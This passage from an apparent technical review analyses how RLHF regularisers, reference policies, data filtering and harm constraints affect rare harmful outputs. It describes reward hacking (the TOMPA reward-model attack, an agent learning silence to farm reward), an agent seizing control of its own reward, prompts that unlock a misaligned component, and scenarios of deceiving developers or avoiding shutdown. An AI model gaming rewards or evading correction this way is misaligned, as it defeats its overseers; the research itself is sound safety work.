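π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · max( 0, r(y) − t )^(1/(α − 1))

where the threshold t makes the divergence equal to ε. Every response that scores below t has zero probability. In the example with harmful, ordinary and excellent responses, any order-2 cap above about 0.073 nats eliminates the harmful one. A KL cap of 0.1 nats left it at just over a quarter of its original probability.

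The order also determines how far an overrated response can rise. For one that begins at one in a million, a cap of 1 nat allows these probabilities:

| Order α | Highest probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.0066% |
| Infinite | 0.00027% |

The same cap on KL allowed 9.5%. A separate cap for each prompt also prevents the policy from concentrating all the deviation that an average cap allows on one rare prompt.

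At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so with a cap of ε, no response can become more than exp(ε) times as common as it is under the reference policy. The reward-maximising policy then drops the lowest-scoring 1 − exp(−ε) share of the reference policy's output and scales up the rest in proportion. AI safety researchers call such a policy a quantilizer.

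It is well suited to removing rare harm. Suppose the harmful responses score lowest and have a total probability of one in a thousand. A cap of about 0.001 nats then removes exactly those responses and leaves the others in their original proportions, even if their scores differ. An overrated response becomes only 0.1% more common. But on a prompt where the reference policy is harmful half the time, the same cap removes only a thousandth of the output, so nearly all the harm remains.

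Best-of-n sampling has similar advantages. The model generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, so no response can become more than n times as common. If harmful responses correctly get the lowest scores, the user sees one only when all n are harmful. This has probability pⁿ, where p is the probability that a single response is harmful. If p is 0.001, best-of-4 reduces it to 10⁻¹², but the model has to generate four responses each time. If p is 0.9 on some prompt, best-of-4 still returns a harmful response 66% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is at most log n, and use this to bound its learned reward under heavy tails.

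They prove a similar bound for their capped objective. It assumes that the probability of a reward at least t away from its average falls at least as fast as 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ), where K sets the scale and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The learned reward can then exceed the reference policy's by at most

K · [ 2^(1/θ) · (ε + A)^(1/θ) + 2 ]

where A depends only on α and θ. A fixed cap therefore rules out an unlimited rise in learned reward, even for θ below 1, where the tail is heavy and a KL cap gives no such guarantee.

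The bound is loose when the cap ε is small. With θ = ½ and α = 2, it is at least 8.9K even at ε = 0, where the policy is identical to the reference and gains nothing. For α = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the simpler limit σ · √(exp(ε) − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 0.32σ.

The problem can return if the reward has heavier tails than the theorem allows. If the probability of a reward above t is t^(−1.5), the construction from *Catastrophic Goodhart* also works against an order-2 cap, because the divergence still shrinks to zero as t grows. The theorem's assumption on tails excludes such power laws.

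A limit on learned reward also doesn't guarantee a good true reward. In the table above, an order-2 cap of 1 nat allows an overrated harmful response to become about 1,300 times as common. With a margin of 1, that adds only about 0.0013 to the learned reward, well within the theorem's limit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by giving a reward heavy tails. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to follow instructions, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. A 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the training reward, and a stronger reward model, called the gold reward, was used to evaluate the results. They raised the size of each training reward to the power κ and kept its sign, with κ equal to 1, 6, 8 or 10. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

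All runs used β = 1 and lasted up to 1,500 steps, with either a KL penalty or a Rényi penalty of order 2 to 10. For every κ above 1, the gold reward under KL rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the training reward generally kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead of raising it to a power produced the same pattern.

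A second experiment used an attack called TOMPA, which searches for token sequences that a reward model scores highly even if they are nonsense. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on 5,000 prompts with eight responses to each. It learned to raise its score from an eight-billion-parameter reward model that received only the response. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the decoded text. Under KL, the separate model's score eventually fell while the training score kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose and then levelled off.

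Both experiments set β to 1 for every penalty, so neither shows that the shape of the Rényi penalty, rather than its strength, made the difference. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so at the same β it penalises a policy at least as strongly. Raising rewards to a high power also makes the largest ones far larger, which has much the same effect as lowering β. A KL run with a larger β might have avoided the collapse too. Each evaluation in the first experiment used 128 prompts. If each prompt received one response, a harmful response with probability one in a thousand would appear in only about 12% of evaluations.

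### Penalising the states an agent reaches

For an agent that acts over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which probabilities it compares. In RLHF, the penalty usually compares the trained and reference policies' action probabilities in each state. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, usually with later steps counting for less.

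Suppose an agent's first action determines whether it spends the next 1,000 steps in a harmful state, and the reference policy chooses the action that leads there 0.1% of the time. A policy that always chooses that action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats at the first step and none afterwards, or about 0.007 nats per step. But the χ² divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures is very large, because this policy spends nearly all its time in a state where the reference policy spends only 0.1% of its time. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two methods are equivalent.

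Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy. For any policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy can reach, they prove that

(gain in true reward)/σ′ ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in learned reward)/σ − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

Here σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the learned and true rewards, both under the reference policy, and χ² compares occupancy measures and omits the ½. Maximising the right-hand side is the same as maximising the learned reward minus β · √χ², with

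β = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

The formula sets β from the accuracy of the reward model, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a β of 0.44σ and one of 0.99 gives 0.14σ. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee in general. Comparing occupancy measures instead is not enough if the penalty still uses KL, since *Catastrophic Goodhart* notes that its results apply to that case too.

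They tested the method in several simulated environments and on a language model, training on a learned or simplified reward and evaluating on a separate true reward. For the language model, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight. Higher is better, and the first two columns are in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose monitoring | Traffic control | Language model |
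|---|---|---|---|
| None | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
| χ² on states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | Same as on actions |
| Untrained reference policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |

In glucose monitoring, where the agent gives insulin to simulated patients, the training reward overemphasised the cost of insulin. Small reductions in each dose kept the agent's actions close to the reference policy's but gradually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising divergence from the reference policy's occupancy prevented this. For the language model, χ² was only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do.

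Average true reward can rise even when one rare harm becomes more common. For example, a prompt might have mostly acceptable responses, which have a reward of 0. One harmful response has probability one in a thousand and correctly scores −1. Another has probability one in a million and a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it +1. The correlation between the true reward and the reward model's scores is 0.998, so the formula sets β to 0.002. The optimal policy never produces the first harmful response, which raises the average true reward, but it produces the second about 19 times as often.

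Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that this method gives only a weak guarantee in the worst case. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable true reward with the given correlation. The resulting objective, with the learned reward rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, is

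(average learned reward) − β · √( χ² − (average learned reward)² ), with β = √(1 − ρ²)/ρ

At a correlation of 0.5, this β is 1.73, compared with 0.87 under the other formula. Subtracting the squared reward inside the root limits the penalty to changes that the learned reward doesn't explain. In the example with two harmful responses, the optimum again removes the correctly scored one, but the probability of the overrated one only doubles, to two in a million. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards in five test environments than the earlier method achieved.

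Both formulas need the correlation, and an estimate of it can easily miss a rare error. In the example, a sample of 100,000 responses would probably not include the overrated one. The learned and true rewards would then agree on the whole sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and both formulas would set β to zero. With no penalty, the optimal policy gives the overrated harmful response every time.

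## How much depends on the reference policy?

If the reward and regularisation weight β are fixed, the probability of a harmful response that is still rare after training is nearly proportional to its probability under the reference policy. A safer reference policy therefore helps whether the reward model scores the response correctly or overrates it, whereas a change in β does not help in both cases.

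### Impossible responses and rare ones

If the reference policy never gives a response, any policy that sometimes gives it has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The optimal policy therefore never gives it either, however highly the reward model scores it and however small β is. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. They prove that under a cap on total variation, only the actions with the highest expected learned reward become more likely. These can include harmful actions that the reference policy never takes.

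An ordinary language model gives every response some probability, but making harmful responses rarer in the reference policy also helps. In the earlier example with two harmful responses, one scored correctly and one overrated, no β could bring both probabilities below about 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. If a safer reference policy made these two responses a hundred times rarer, this floor would fall to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸, at the same β of 0.174.

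A safer reference policy helps less when the regularisation weight β is low. In that example, the reference policy gave the overrated response a probability of one in 100 million, and the response made up half of the output at a β of about 0.054. Reducing that initial probability to one in ten billion lowers the threshold only to 0.043.

### Resetting the reference between rounds

A developer who trains in several rounds can keep the original reference policy π₀ throughout or replace it with the latest model before each round. Replacing it acts like lowering β, as in the earlier example of three rounds. With the same reward r and weight β each time,

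π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with weight β/k, so resets strengthen both suppression and amplification. With the same two harmful responses as before, a margin of 1 for each and a β of 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Rounds | Equivalent single weight | Correctly scored response | Overrated response |
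|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.167 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 83% |

The KL divergence from the current reference gives little warning of this. It stays at or below 0.4 nats in all ten rounds, yet the final policy is 14.8 nats from the original reference.

If the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the rewards add up, and the exponent becomes (r₁ + … + r_k)/β. The effect of a mistake that raters correct after five rounds therefore stays in the reference policy. If the corrected reward model scores the response 1 below the acceptable ones, it takes five more rounds to bring the response back to its original probability. After the first five rounds, however, raters need only about 14,000 samples, instead of 300 million, for a 95% chance of seeing the response.

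### A reference policy learned by imitation

The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict human text, so it only approximates the people who wrote that text. It may give a small probability to things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues ask whether keeping a policy close to such a model also keeps it close to how those people would behave.

A policy close to a good imitator need not be close to the person it imitates, because KL divergences don't add up as distances do. If a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action and the imitator takes it once in a million times, the person's divergence from the imitator is about a millionth of a nat, so the imitator predicts the person extremely well. A policy within 1 nat of the imitator can take the action 9.5% of the time, as calculated earlier for an overrated response. That policy's divergence from the person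 is infinite, because the person never takes the action.

Cohen and colleagues prove that collecting more data does very little to solve the problem, even for an idealised Bayesian imitator. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable hypothesis about how people choose their actions. A hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write as a program starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, and the imitator adjusts the weights as data arrive.

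The proof takes a hypothesis that fits the data and constructs a variant that behaves identically until an event that has never happened before. After the event, the variant switches to a policy with nearly the highest achievable reward. If programming the switch takes b extra bits, mainly to describe the event and the reward and to search for the policy, the variant's initial weight is at least 2⁻ᵇ times the original's. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then.

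When the event happens, at least 2⁻ᵇ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the switch. A policy that switches with certainty diverges from the imitator by at most b bits, or 0.69b nats, including everything it does afterwards. If b is 20, this bound is about 13.9 nats, roughly the divergence needed to make a one-in-a-million response certain.

With penalty weight β, the switch improves on imitation if it raises total reward by more than 0.69bβ. Over a long task, even a small gain per step can exceed this threshold. If switching earns an extra 0.01 per step for 100,000 steps, the total gain is 1,000. When b is 20, the penalty outweighs that gain only if β exceeds 72.

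More training data helps only by including more events, so that the simplest event yet to occur takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL cap that prevents near-maximal reward can therefore rise only extremely slowly as data accumulate.

The theorem concerns reward, and it implies danger only if nearly maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. The paper argues that this is plausible for a capable agent that could seize control of its own reward. It also acknowledges that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, so it tests for a similar effect in a real language model.

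### The silent teacher

They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and served as the reference policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive another model judged the reply to be.

Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a suitable weight. Once the agent found a successful strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from making progress. They then capped the total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

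Under a 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. Under a 10-nat cap, it moved towards silence less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the reference policy's teacher over the trained one 84.7% of the time under the 10-nat cap and 88.7% under the 20-nat cap.

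A cap of 10 nats allows a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference policy shows about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. They infer that the agent's divergence from the human source of the text was above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral was not. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure how often such conversations occur. The experiment also doesn't test whether high-reward policies have short descriptions, which the theorem relies on, because silence was a simple strategy for reasons other than its high reward.

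The experiment gives clearer evidence about how to measure divergence. With the same cap on total divergence, the agent stayed silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more often at 20. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and remaining silent added little. A developer who looked only at average divergence per token would see it fall as the conversation grew longer, even though the agent's behaviour was no closer to the reference.

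### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses with the most weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. For example, with two equally weighted hypotheses:

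| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reply | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Alternative reply | 9.9% | 20% | 14.95% | 9.9% |
| Harmful reply | 0.1% | 0 | 0.05% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10.1% |

Training can amplify the harmful reply if the reference policy is the average, but not if it is the minimum (the pessimistic imitator). If the hypotheses the imitator keeps include the true description of the trusted people, no action is more probable under the imitator than under those people. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so a cap on divergence from the imitator also caps divergence from the people. Every policy that meets the cap therefore gives zero probability to anything the people would never do, for any β above zero and any error in the reward.

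Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the rule for keeping hypotheses is permissive enough. A more permissive rule produces more disagreement, and so more requests for help. They cite an earlier proof that the probability of asking for help tends to zero over time.

Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator for language models. Several trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. The imitator would also still assign a positive probability to any response that trusted people give, even very rarely.

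### A different reference for harmful prompts

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, make a smaller change that works with existing models. They point out that the usual KL term pulls the trained model towards the reference policy's answers even when the prompt asks for something harmful. On those prompts, their objective, called E-RLHF, compares the trained model with the reference policy's answers to a safer version of the prompt:

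E[r(x, y)] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x_s) )

Here x is the harmful prompt and x_s is the safer version, which can be just x preceded by a sentence asking for an ethical response. Ordinary prompts keep the usual penalty. After training, users' prompts don't need the added sentence, because the model has learned to answer x without it.

In the formula for the optimum, π₀(y|x_s) replaces π₀(y|x). Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt harmfully 10% of the time, and the added sentence reduces this to 0.1%. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's probability of a harmful answer falls from 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.

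The method assumes that someone can tell which prompts are harmful and that the safer version still produces sensible answers. Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the prompts in their preference data. A harmful prompt that the labelling missed would keep its old reference policy.

They tested a version of the objective adapted to DPO. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the model complied with an average of 36.95% across direct requests and ten kinds of jailbreak, compared with 42.00% for ordinary DPO. For direct requests alone, the rate was 23.5%, compared with 27.5%. On 100 requests from AdvBench, a similar collection, the average was 20.89%, compared with 28.40%. The model scored slightly lower on a standard test of helpfulness, at 6.6 compared with 6.8. Adding the safety sentence to every prompt during training made the model less safe than adding it only to harmful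 ones.

These improvements were modest, and the failure remained common. The tests also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, so they don't measure how likely rare harmful answers are.

### When a prompt changes the odds

Every calculation of a residual probability applies to a particular prompt. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study how far a prompt can raise the probability of a behaviour that training has made rare. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

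P = a · P₋ + (1 − a) · P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and a is the share of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt changes the shares in the same way as evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the two components differ by an average of more than d nats per sentence, the theorem guarantees that some prompt of at most

( log(1/a) + log(1/ε) + log 4 ) / d

sentences makes the model's average behaviour as bad as the bad component's, to within ε. (Wolf and colleagues write β for d, which has nothing to do with the regularisation weight.)

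The length depends on a only through its logarithm. If RLHF with a reward gap Δ multiplies the odds of the bad component by exp(−Δ/β) and changes nothing else, it adds Δ/(βd) sentences to this bound. Halving β squares the factor by which RLHF reduces harm on ordinary prompts, but only doubles the number of added sentences. The theorem doesn't apply if a is exactly zero.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities for Llama 2 models and two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Possible values of log(1/a) ranged from 18 to 30, or shares between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Values of d ranged from 5 to 20. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, RLHF would then add between half a sentence and two sentences.

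There is no natural way to extract the components of a real model, so these estimates used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. For agreeableness, behaviour changed at close to the predicted three sentences. The researchers also found hints that RLHF makes the bad component easier to distinguish while making it rarer, which would shorten the required prompt, but they leave this as a conjecture.

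The mixture assumption doesn't suit every rare harm. It requires a component that behaves badly on average after any prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the text becomes. A model that adopts a hostile persona might fit this description, but one that occasionally misplaces a decimal point in a dose probably wouldn't. The theory also assumes that responses to all prompts come from one fixed distribution over text, but RLHF can train the responses to particular prompts. It may therefore suppress a behaviour on prompts that would otherwise trigger it, if the training covers them.

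### Removing harmful material before RLHF

Another way to get a safer reference policy is to change its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed dual-use biology material. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version, which used a classifier to check documents containing suspect terms, used less than 1% as much compute as training.

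The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that tested related knowledge without offering a choice of answers, and their general abilities showed no clear decline. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant science restored little of the knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pretraining failed after much less training. This suggests that filtering can remove a capability that later safety training would only make less likely to appear. But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt, so harmful answers were still possible.

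Filtering can also affect a model's inclinations. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, removed most discussion of AI from the training data of models of the same size. They then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Before any later training, filtering reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the data, reduced it from 45% to 9%. On questions that the researchers had not written such documents for, the share fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with the added documents.

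The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The additions also lowered average performance on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model for each condition and used no reinforcement learning after pretraining. The rates they measured are also far above the one-in-a-million rates considered here, so it is unclear whether the same change in data would reduce a very rare behaviour by the same proportion.

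Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where a worse starting model led to a better final one. They trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text, with or without added posts from the forum 4chan, and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100. The figures below are for the mixture with 10% toxic text:

| Test and stage | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
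|---|---|---|
| Toxigen, before DPO | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Toxigen, after DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, before DPO | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, after DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 |

By the odds formula, less harm in the reference policy should mean less harm after training if the reward gap and β stay the same. In one study, however, models trained on data with 10% toxic text scored better after DPO than models trained on clean data. With 20% toxic text, the scores were worse than with 10% but still better than with clean data. The likely explanation is that the starting model also affects how well training works. Models trained on some toxic text had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which could make toxicity easier for later training to suppress.

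Tice and colleagues report something similar. Before DPO, their model with extra documents about misbehaving AI was more misaligned than the unfiltered model on questions related to those documents, but after DPO it was less misaligned. As a compromise, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful passages to explain why they are harmful, which keeps their useful information.

Studies agree less about when to make such changes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting at the beginning of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, helps under ordinary use. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from documents added in the last 1% of training. The two studies used different data and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

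The usual reference policy for RLHF is a fine-tuned model, which can also pick up harmful tendencies from its fine-tuning data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic records of AI agents at work. Another model had written some of these records under instructions to misbehave. Removing the harmful actions from the records didn't remove the misalignment they caused. The researchers suspect that traces of the instructions remained in details such as which tools the agents used and in what order, but they haven't established this.

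A filter may therefore need to screen for more than visibly harmful content. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filters data using a model's forecast of how much misalignment a dataset will cause. On UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations, this filter led to the least added misalignment in all four models tested, tying with a conventional classifier on one.

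## Can a harm penalty, a constraint or a tail-risk objective remove it?

A harm penalty, a limit on expected harm and a tail-risk objective can each reduce the probability of a harmful response below any tolerance above zero, provided that the response is identified as harmful. Under a KL penalty, none of them makes that probability exactly zero at a finite setting. Blocking makes it exactly zero, but only for responses that a classifier flags.

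### The size of the penalty

Suppose a classifier flags harmful responses and the developer subtracts λ from the reward of each one. If the reward is otherwise the same for every response, the reward gap is λ, and the odds formula gives the smallest penalty that meets a tolerance τ:

λ = β · log( [p/(1 − p)] / [τ/(1 − τ)] )

At β = 0.1, reducing the probability of harm from one in a thousand to one in a billion requires a λ of 1.38. Each further tenfold reduction requires raising λ by only 0.23.

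Real rewards rarely score harmful and safe answers equally. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where a full answer is more helpful than a refusal but far less safe. If the helpfulness reward is higher by 1 for the harmful answer, λ must also offset that difference, so the required penalty rises to 2.38.

One advantage of penalising flagged responses over lowering β is that the relative probabilities of all unflagged responses stay the same, however large the penalty is. A penalty proportional to a continuous harm score lacks this advantage, because a large weight also shifts probability between acceptable responses whose scores differ only slightly. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on such a score, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either safety or helpfulness at the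 expense of the other.

No penalty affects harm that the classifier misses. If it misses 1% of the harmful responses in the example, the probabilities at β = 0.1 are:

| Penalty λ | Flagged harm | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.38 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Harm that the classifier misses makes up more than half of the total at a λ of 0.5, and almost all of it at a λ of 1. To keep the total harm rate to one in a billion, the classifier could miss no more than about one harmful response in a million. The final harm classifier of Dai and colleagues labelled 85.83% of test responses correctly. The errors include false alarms as well as misses, so this doesn't give the miss rate, but it suggests that such classifiers were far from missing only one in a million. If the helpfulness reward favours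 the missed responses, training makes them more common, as it does with any response the reward overrates.

### Blocking flagged responses

As λ grows without limit, the optimum approaches a policy that never gives a flagged response. If the model is at the KL-regularised optimum, a filter that discards each response the classifier flags and draws again produces exactly this policy without further training. Both the filter and the limit remove the flagged responses and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

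The average number of draws is 1/(1 − f), where f is the probability of a flagged response. This is 1.001 when f is 0.1% and 10 when f is 90%. The system can instead return a refusal after the first flag, which avoids the extra draws.

A filter checks every response that users would see, so it can block a harmful response even if training never sampled it. It also doesn't require the network to represent a probability of zero. But anyone who obtains the model's weights can run the model without the filter.

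Using the same classifier for the penalty and the filter does not reduce the 10⁻⁵ of missed harm. A second classifier that also misses 1% of harmful responses, independently of the first, would reduce it to 10⁻⁷. But the two classifiers may well miss some of the same responses, so the real reduction could be much smaller.

Filtering is older than most of the methods discussed here. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, note that early work on chatbot safety relied on it. Dai and colleagues recommend checking the model's inputs and outputs alongside their own training method.

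### A limit on expected harm

The formula for λ requires the starting probability of harm and the size of any reward advantage, which a developer rarely knows. Constrained RLHF lets the developer set a limit on harm instead, and training looks for the penalty that meets it. In the version that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives, the problem is to maximise

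E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

where c is the cost, a learned score for how harmful a response is. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty of λ times the cost and adjusts λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that also take images, uses the rule

log λ (new) = log λ (old) + a · λ (old) · (average cost above the limit)

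with a as the learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once it is below.

If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, the expected cost is the residual probability q. With a neutral reward, the multiplier then settles at the value of λ in the penalty formula. The constraint changes how the developer sets the penalty, but a fixed penalty of the same size would give the same policy.

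This procedure fails under a KL penalty when the limit is zero. The constrained problem has a solution, which is the optimum with its harmful responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. But the penalised optimum keeps q above zero for every finite λ, so it never reaches that solution. The average cost therefore always exceeds the limit, and λ keeps rising.

The penalty λ rises more and more slowly. Suppose each update adds q to λ, and the policy reaches its new optimum before the next update. After t updates, q is about p / (1 + pt/β). If p is one in a thousand and β = 0.1, q takes about 100 million updates to fall to one in a billion. A fixed penalty of 1.38 gives the same optimum from the start. A developer who wants a very low probability of harm would do better to set a positive limit or start with a large λ.

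One detail of the implementation can also stop an ever-larger multiplier from working. *Safe RLHF-V* includes the KL term in both the reward and the cost, then divides the combined loss by 1 + λ. If the KL term has the same weight b in both, the objective becomes

( r − λc ) / (1 + λ) − b · KL

The weight on the cost is λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1, so the penalty stays finite however large the multiplier λ is. The penalty can therefore reduce the odds of harm by at most a factor of exp(Δ/b), where Δ is the gap in cost and b is the regularisation weight. For Δ = 1 and b = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, the same as for ordinary RLHF with those values.

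Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every response, but they found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the expected cost instead. Their raters judged helpfulness and safety separately, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

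That is a large improvement, but one response in 41 is still harmful. The method is designed to produce roughly this result, because once the average cost meets the limit, the multiplier shrinks and training shifts towards helpfulness.

### What an average cost can hide

In these systems, safe responses usually have negative costs, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

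They also observed the problem in training. One of their starting models already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and training with that limit made it no safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe. The equivalence relies on taking the worst case over all positive multipliers, however large. But the multiplier is finite at every point in training, so the KL penalty in their objective keeps harmful responses possible.

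Even with negative costs set to zero, the average harm probability can meet its limit while a rare prompt stays far above it. Suppose ordinary prompts have a harm probability of one in a thousand before training, and one prompt in a million contains a phrase that raises it to 90%. Limiting the average to one in a billion gives a λ of about 1.38 at β = 0.1. The same multiplier applies to every prompt, so it divides the odds of harm by about a million on each. Prompts with the phrase then have a harm probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is 9,000 times the limit, but they contribute less than 1% of the average.

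Bringing that prompt below one in a billion as well takes a λ of 2.29. The developer can easily apply this larger penalty, but cannot tell from the average that it is needed.

### A limit with stated confidence

A model can meet a limit on average cost on its training prompts by luck and exceed it on others. Chittepu and colleagues address this with HC-RLHF, which divides the prompts into two sets. It trains a model on the first set under a deliberately strict constraint, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to stay within the limit. It then measures the model's cost on the second set and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average. The algorithm returns the model if this bound is below the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

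The guarantee is that the algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This can happen only if the confidence bound is wrong, which has probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the average of the measured costs follows a normal distribution. If the cost is almost always the same but very rarely enormous, this assumption fails until the test is large enough to contain the rare case.

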